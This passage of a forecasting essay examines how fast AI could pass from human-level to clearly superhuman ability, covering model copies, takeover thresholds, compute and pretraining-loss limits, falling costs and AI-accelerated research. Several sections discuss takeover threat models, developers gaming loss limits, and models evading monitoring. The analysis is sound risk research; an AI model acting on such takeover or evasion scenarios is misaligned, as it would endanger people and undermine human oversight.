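Logarithmic scaling doesn't limit this danger, because it applies only to the quality of each copy. Ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many copies. If anything, poor returns to quality give an operator more reason to use extra chips to run more copies.

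Copies also have weaknesses. They run on chips that people own and can switch off, and they all share one model's blind spots. Seven million workers would be fewer than one for every thousand people alive. How many copies it takes to do serious harm depends on the harm. A few hundred copies with expert hacking skills might be able to disable a power grid, but seizing control of a country would probably take far more.

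If Karnofsky is right, the warning has to come from systems below human level. At Greenblatt's rate, about four orders of magnitude separate the median professional from the best one, which could leave some time. But current models are already well inside that range in many fields.

### The difference in ability

The LessWrong essay on logarithmic scaling puts the danger somewhat higher, at a system about 100 IQ points ahead of the people it is in conflict with. The essay argues that on a logarithmic scale, the difference between two opponents' IQs matters rather than the ratio, so an opponent with an IQ of 300 would beat one with 200 about as reliably as 200 would beat 100.

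The 100 points follow from the 50-point width of the curve for a typical test question. If two opponents are 100 points apart and a problem's difficulty lies halfway between them, the stronger one solves it 99% of the time and the weaker one 1% of the time. If the stronger side can choose the contest, it will choose one that depends on problems like this. The author concludes that a system with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its developers got its goals wrong.

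At the essay's rate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of training compute, gaining 100 points takes two orders of magnitude, or two years at the growth rate the essay assumes. At Greenblatt's rate of about 18 points, it takes between five and six orders of magnitude. The warning before AI reaches the essay's level of danger could therefore be short or long, depending on which rate is right.

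Results from games suggest that a head start can make up for a large difference in ability. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two extra stones and plenty of time, and Leela's advantage shrank when its human opponents had longer to think. In a real conflict, people would start with the money, the weapons and the data centres. But KataGo had to play Go by the agreed rules. The essay assumes that the stronger side can choose the contest, so people's best protection may be to prevent an AI from doing that.

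### Ability in one field

A system could also be dangerous because of a single skill. Hacking is a likely candidate, because a program can check whether an attack has worked. The best models AISI tested already had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours. An index averaged over many fields would place such a model lower on the scale than its hacking ability alone would.

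Defenders can use the same hacking skill to find and fix flaws in their own software, and one participant in the forum discussion wanted companies to scale up existing systems for this purpose. The danger from a given level of hacking ability therefore depends partly on who gets it first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

### Limits on training compute

Regulators have mostly set the threshold by training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to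 tell the government about training runs above it and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026.

If H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, about 2,900 of them reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 29,000 reach 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds as a first filter. A regulator can use them to decide which models deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide what the developer must do. They concede that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model. Developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute,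 because that usually produces a weaker model. Small firms avoid the paperwork because they can't afford such large runs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and that no deployed model had yet reached the US figure. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so a government can't know whether its threshold is too high or too low.

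She also argues that small models keep overtaking large ones. For example, LLaMA-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. That comparison exaggerates her point, because the thresholds count compute, and Meta trained its small model for unusually long. If Falcon was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it took about five times as much compute as LLaMA-3 8B. It is still a problem for a rule that treats compute as a sign of risk if the weaker model took five times as much.

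Later models strengthen her case. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it above the EU's line. GLM-5, from 2026, is much more capable, but its main training run took only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the line. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the 10²⁶ line, so a regulator who relied on that threshold alone would have missed some of the strongest systems in the world.

Another weak point is how to count later stages of training. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, and California's law counts reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. That was reasonable in mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1. Since then, reinforcement learning has produced gains like the one from GPT-4o to o3,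 and developers have put much more compute into it.

Neither way of counting includes the compute customers use to run the finished model, which Hooker lists among the main omissions. Giving a model 20 times as many tokens may let a user complete much longer hacking tasks without changing the training total.

A threshold on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a model can run. The US order separately required owners to report clusters rated above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Since 16 H100s can run nearly 600 copies of GLM-5.3 at once, a cluster just below the reporting threshold could run more than 3 million.

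### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better efficiency. Developers with the most compute can build more capable models, and developers with less compute can reach abilities they previously couldn't afford. The largest companies will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will follow as the cost falls.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about 15 months and 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. A training run that cost $1 billion would cost about $28 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. A compute threshold just low enough to include the first developer would soon miss everyone who followed. The delay still gives governments and software companies time to prepare while only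 a few companies have the ability. That time ends early if the first developer publishes the model or someone steals it, because others then need only the hardware to run it.

Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentage-based threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But if some ability is dangerous at a fixed level, models that have it would no longer be regulated once enough better models appeared. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that existing models are fairly harmless, or that the rules burden too many small firms, as a reason to raise it.

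Models with narrow skills may need their own compute limits. The US order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Byrnes's view of the brain leads to a more pessimistic conclusion. If a human-level system can run on one graphics card, as he thinks likely, then limits on large clusters would do little to stop people from running it. They might not prevent training either. By his figures, a brain does about 10²³ FLOP while a person grows up, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A thousand gaming cards could do that much in two weeks at their rated speed. Nobody has a learning method that efficient, and limits on large clusters might delay the discovery of one if the research needs large experiments. But they would have little effect once someone had published the method.

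### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would also agree in advance on how to test the models and what to disclose. OpenAI employees quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

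The main advantage of a loss threshold over a compute threshold is that efficiency gains in pretraining don't weaken it. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the threshold. A reader quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute for this reason.

OpenAI has trained models with a loss below 0.8, according to overfeed.news, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three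 years at the earlier one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea but objected that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) lists them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If the most advanced closed models behave like the open-weight ones Ivanov tested, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov notes that halving it might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowing.

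Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) both give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Compute thresholds are better in this respect, because a developer can't fake a smaller training run so easily.

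His other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss might slow the growth of ability while making each new model riskier.

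Even honest developers would need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1 per word, but one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.5. Their losses per token are then 0.77 and 0.67, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily set up such a test.

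Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that builds up while the limit holds, as companies keep improving their training methods without fully using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, ability could rise very quickly, without the gradual warning that logarithmic scaling seems to offer. Anthropic raised the same concern in a later post, according to Lorica. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and companies could later add rules on algorithms and post-training. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post disagreed and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

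Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网科技 reports that he thinks these measures would fit a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set period before using it internally to develop stronger AI. The wait would guarantee some time to examine each new model, even one far more capable than the last.

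## How quickly could AI cross the gap?

The time people have to respond depends on how fast developers cross the gap between human-level and clearly superhuman AI. The gap is measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so converting it to years requires a growth rate.

Genewein and colleagues build their growth rate from three trends. Better chips have increased compute per dollar about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They describe this as conservative and warn that errors in the three factors compound.

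The algorithmic factor is especially hard to measure. Replacing the threefold gain with the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated raises the total to 22.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual gain from better algorithms and data at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

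By the earlier estimates, a system six standard deviations beyond the best human needs 1.8 to 5 orders of magnitude more effective training compute. The lower figure comes from a rate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, and the higher one from Greenblatt's rate. The table shows how long each increase would take.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for 1.8 orders | Time for 5 orders |
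|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 3.8 years | 10.5 years |
| Algorithms and chips, with constant spending | 4.5-fold | 2.8 years | 7.7 years |
| Algorithms, chips and spending | 10-fold | 1.8 years | 5 years |
| The same, with sixfold algorithmic gains | 22.5-fold | 1.3 years | 3.7 years |

The clock starts when a model matches the best human experts, which will happen in different years in different fields.

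Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. Ten years of that growth would turn a $10 billion cluster into a $95 trillion one, which is close to the annual output of the world economy. Crossing five orders of magnitude at the rates Genewein and colleagues use would take a little under five years and a 78-fold rise in spending. If spending stayed flat from the start, it would take nearly eight years.

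### The price of a fixed ability

After a developer builds an AI system, the cost of running an equally capable one falls over time, even if nobody builds a more capable one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

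Market prices have fallen faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. By their figures, it fell six times as fast as the price of computing.

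Their most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could do it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The later rate supports their explanation because it is close to the 4.5-fold a year that better chips and algorithms would produce by themselves. This pattern may help explain why an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark.

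Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year at the frontier. They then looked only at open-weight models, to control for competition. Genewein and colleagues take from this work an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about threefold a year. Attributing the whole 13-fold fall to algorithms would therefore overestimate algorithmic progress several times over.

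A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall in price reflects AI companies selling at a loss. Another pointed out that a benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries, checking and having a person approve the result, and expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly. The GLM-5.3 example supports the second commenter, because a person's time to check each attempt cost about ten times as much as the attempt itself.

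Even so, falling costs would shorten the time in which only a few companies could run a clearly superhuman system. At Greenblatt's rate, the first such system might need 3,000 H100s, worth $120 million. If costs fell fourfold a year, hardware that did the same work would cost $7.5 million two years later. If they fell 13-fold a year, it would cost about $700,000.

Cheaper equivalents of old models don't always replace the best new ones. Genewein and colleagues expect that attackers and defenders in computer security will keep needing the strongest models, because each side has to keep up with the other. Companies may also spend the savings from cheaper models on research instead of on serving more customers.

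### What changed in 2026

Average growth rates from the last decade may already be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses and estimated that loss fell seven times faster on the second line than on the first, though the second line covers less than a year of releases. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

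In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the change to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. gw estimates that OpenAI trained the model underlying GPT-6.2 Astra five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for one more large training run of the usual three to four months. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then used chips it already had. Loss would fall more slowly once the backlog was used up.

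Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR also found a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but the change was less obvious, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog would have less catching up to do. But the two companies measure loss on different text, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared directly.

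The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index show no similar break in early 2026. In a research note in December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, as happened with o1 and o3. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from longer reasoning at first and more from pretraining later. The indexes, which let models write at length, rose steadily throughout. METR presents this as a possible explanation and says its notes get less review than its reports.

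If the indexes are right, the change in loss alone is not a reason to expect OpenAI's models to cross the gap seven times as fast.

### Progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence of faster progress in ability itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

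METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

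If a company's score on the index starts rising twice as fast, and each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds the same number of points, a company that used to gain one order of magnitude a year now gains two. Its effective compute then grows 100-fold a year instead of tenfold. At that pace, gaining 1.8 orders of magnitude would take 11 months, and gaining 5 would take two and a half years. But effective compute may have grown more slowly than this if a new training method also raised the number of points gained per order of magnitude.

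According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. It reports that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

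### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts because a speed-up from AI could grow as AI improves, while one from a single new training method might not.

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must account for the entire speed-up, and Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates above give similar figures. Doubling the overall pace, measured in orders of magnitude per year, would require algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast if they usually improve threefold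 a year, or 2.7 times as fast if they usually improve sixfold.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, she estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour.

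Cotra compares ten times the labour to giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about 12 times, close to her result. But people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and her calculation depends on a simple formula that nobody has tested at such speeds.

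The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the change at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, he notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models first showed a similar speedup in late 2025, which may simply be because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

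METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. But it claims that AI has become the main reason progress is still fast, and Anthropic removed the evidence for that claim. The public data fit nostalgebraist's account about as well, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after its single change. These data support METR's finding that Anthropic sped up more strongly than they support its estimate of AI's share.

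Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, defined as a doubling of its pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra reports that the company told investors it might soon meet this threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

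### What happens when AI does all the research?

Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At his rate of 1.2 standard deviations of ability per order of magnitude, that growth would add about seven standard deviations. A system that matched the best human experts at the start of the year would be clearly superhuman before the year ended.

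Six orders of magnitude from better algorithms alone would equal about 8 years of progress if the usual gain is sixfold a year, or 13 years if it is threefold. In Cotra's formula, research speed grows with the square root of labour. Making that progress in one year would therefore take roughly 60 to 160 times the usual labour, if the compute for experiments stays the same. Greenblatt's 20,000 fast copies would do the work of a million researchers, which is 500 times the labour at a company with 2,000 human researchers. His median is therefore possible under these assumptions, with some labour left over to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

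Training time may be a tighter limit. If a large run takes three months, a company can train only four successive generations of models in a year, so each would have to improve on the last by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Researchers could avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model with further training, or by finding better ways to run it.

In *Updates from METR report* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable AI does more research labour, this adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces an even more capable AI. He asks whether the loop is strong enough to speed up with a fixed stock of chips.

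The answer depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Suppose that each doubling of all research effort so far produces r doublings of software efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but it also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If effort grows in proportion to their number, the time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of

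2^(1/r) / 2

When r is above 1, this factor is less than one, so progress accelerates. For example, with r = 1.25, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first order of magnitude took a year, the second would take less than eight months, and all five would take about two and a half years.

But if experiments also need compute, and the square-root formula holds, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only 1.4. With the same r, each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before. The first order of magnitude still takes a year, but the second takes two, and all five take 31 years in total. The value of r is only illustrative, and real companies would keep adding chips. Still, the same assumption about ideas gives either two and a half years or 31, depending on how much researchers can do without more compute for experiments.

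Davidson thinks the METR findings most strengthen the case for the first stage of the loop. AI's contribution to research appears to have grown very fast while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. The findings are weaker evidence about the second stage. They count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but they don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. Even progress limited in this way could be fast. At five times the usual pace of one order of magnitude a year, AI would cross Greenblatt's five-order gap in a year.

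Davidson also suggests that researchers may be able to discover some algorithms only by training larger models. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips would run out of such discoveries, however many AI researchers it employed. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident. Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but is far from certain.

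Logarithmic scaling slows this process but doesn't rule out rapid change. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, ability rises at a constant rate. But if the tenfold increases come after 12 months, then 8, then 5, ability rises faster and faster, even though each increase adds no more ability than the last. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and logarithmic scaling doesn't limit their number.

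Genewein and colleagues discuss the extreme case of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity at a finite date, less than three years after the start in the example with r = 1.25 and no shortage of compute. Nothing in nature grows this way for long, and they expect obstacles to slow the growth into an S-shaped curve well before that date. Nobody knows what level of ability AI would have reached when it slows.

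### Physical limits

Physics limits how energy-efficient ordinary chips can become. An H100 uses about 700 watts at a rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 200 million times the 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules that Landauer's principle requires for erasing one bit. But an ordinary chip erases many bits in each arithmetic operation. If it has to erase about a thousand, efficiency could improve by at most a factor of about 200,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude, which agrees with the LessWrong essay's estimate of at most about five.

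The brain shows that some of this improvement is achievable. It runs on 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, it uses about 1/35 as much energy per operation as an H100. Engineers may need decades to approach the limit. If energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the same rate as compute per dollar, an improvement of five orders of magnitude would take 28 years.

The essay's estimate that algorithms can also improve by about five orders of magnitude is less certain, because it isn't based on a physical limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough guess that people learn more efficiently than language models by about the same factor, though the human brain may not be the most efficient learner possible. At the usual annual gains of threefold or sixfold, that much improvement would take roughly 10 or 6 years, respectively. Automated research could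 shorten this.

Chips and algorithms might therefore supply about ten of the 18 orders of magnitude that an IQ of 1,000 would require at the essay's rate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts, and getting the other eight orders from more hardware would take 10⁸ times as much power, or 7 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is about 2,000 times the world's average electricity generation, or 4% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Training for ten years instead of 100 days would supply only about one and a half of the eight orders.

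Data would run short too. Nine orders of magnitude more training data for a model like GLM-5 would be about 3 × 10²² tokens. All the models on OpenRouter together would need more than three million years to process that many tokens at their October 2026 rate.

The gap to a clearly superhuman system is much smaller. Even if all five of Greenblatt's orders of magnitude came from physical compute, GLM-5's training data would have to grow only about 300-fold, to 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The models on OpenRouter process roughly that many tokens in a year. Few people have that much good text, but Genewein and colleagues think developers could train on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This should work best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming.

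Ten orders of magnitude more compute would add 500 IQ points at the essay's rate, or 12 standard deviations at Greenblatt's. Either gain would put AI well beyond any human expert. The laws of physics would therefore not stop AI between human level and clearly superhuman level, though a developer could run out of money, electricity or chips long before reaching physical limits.
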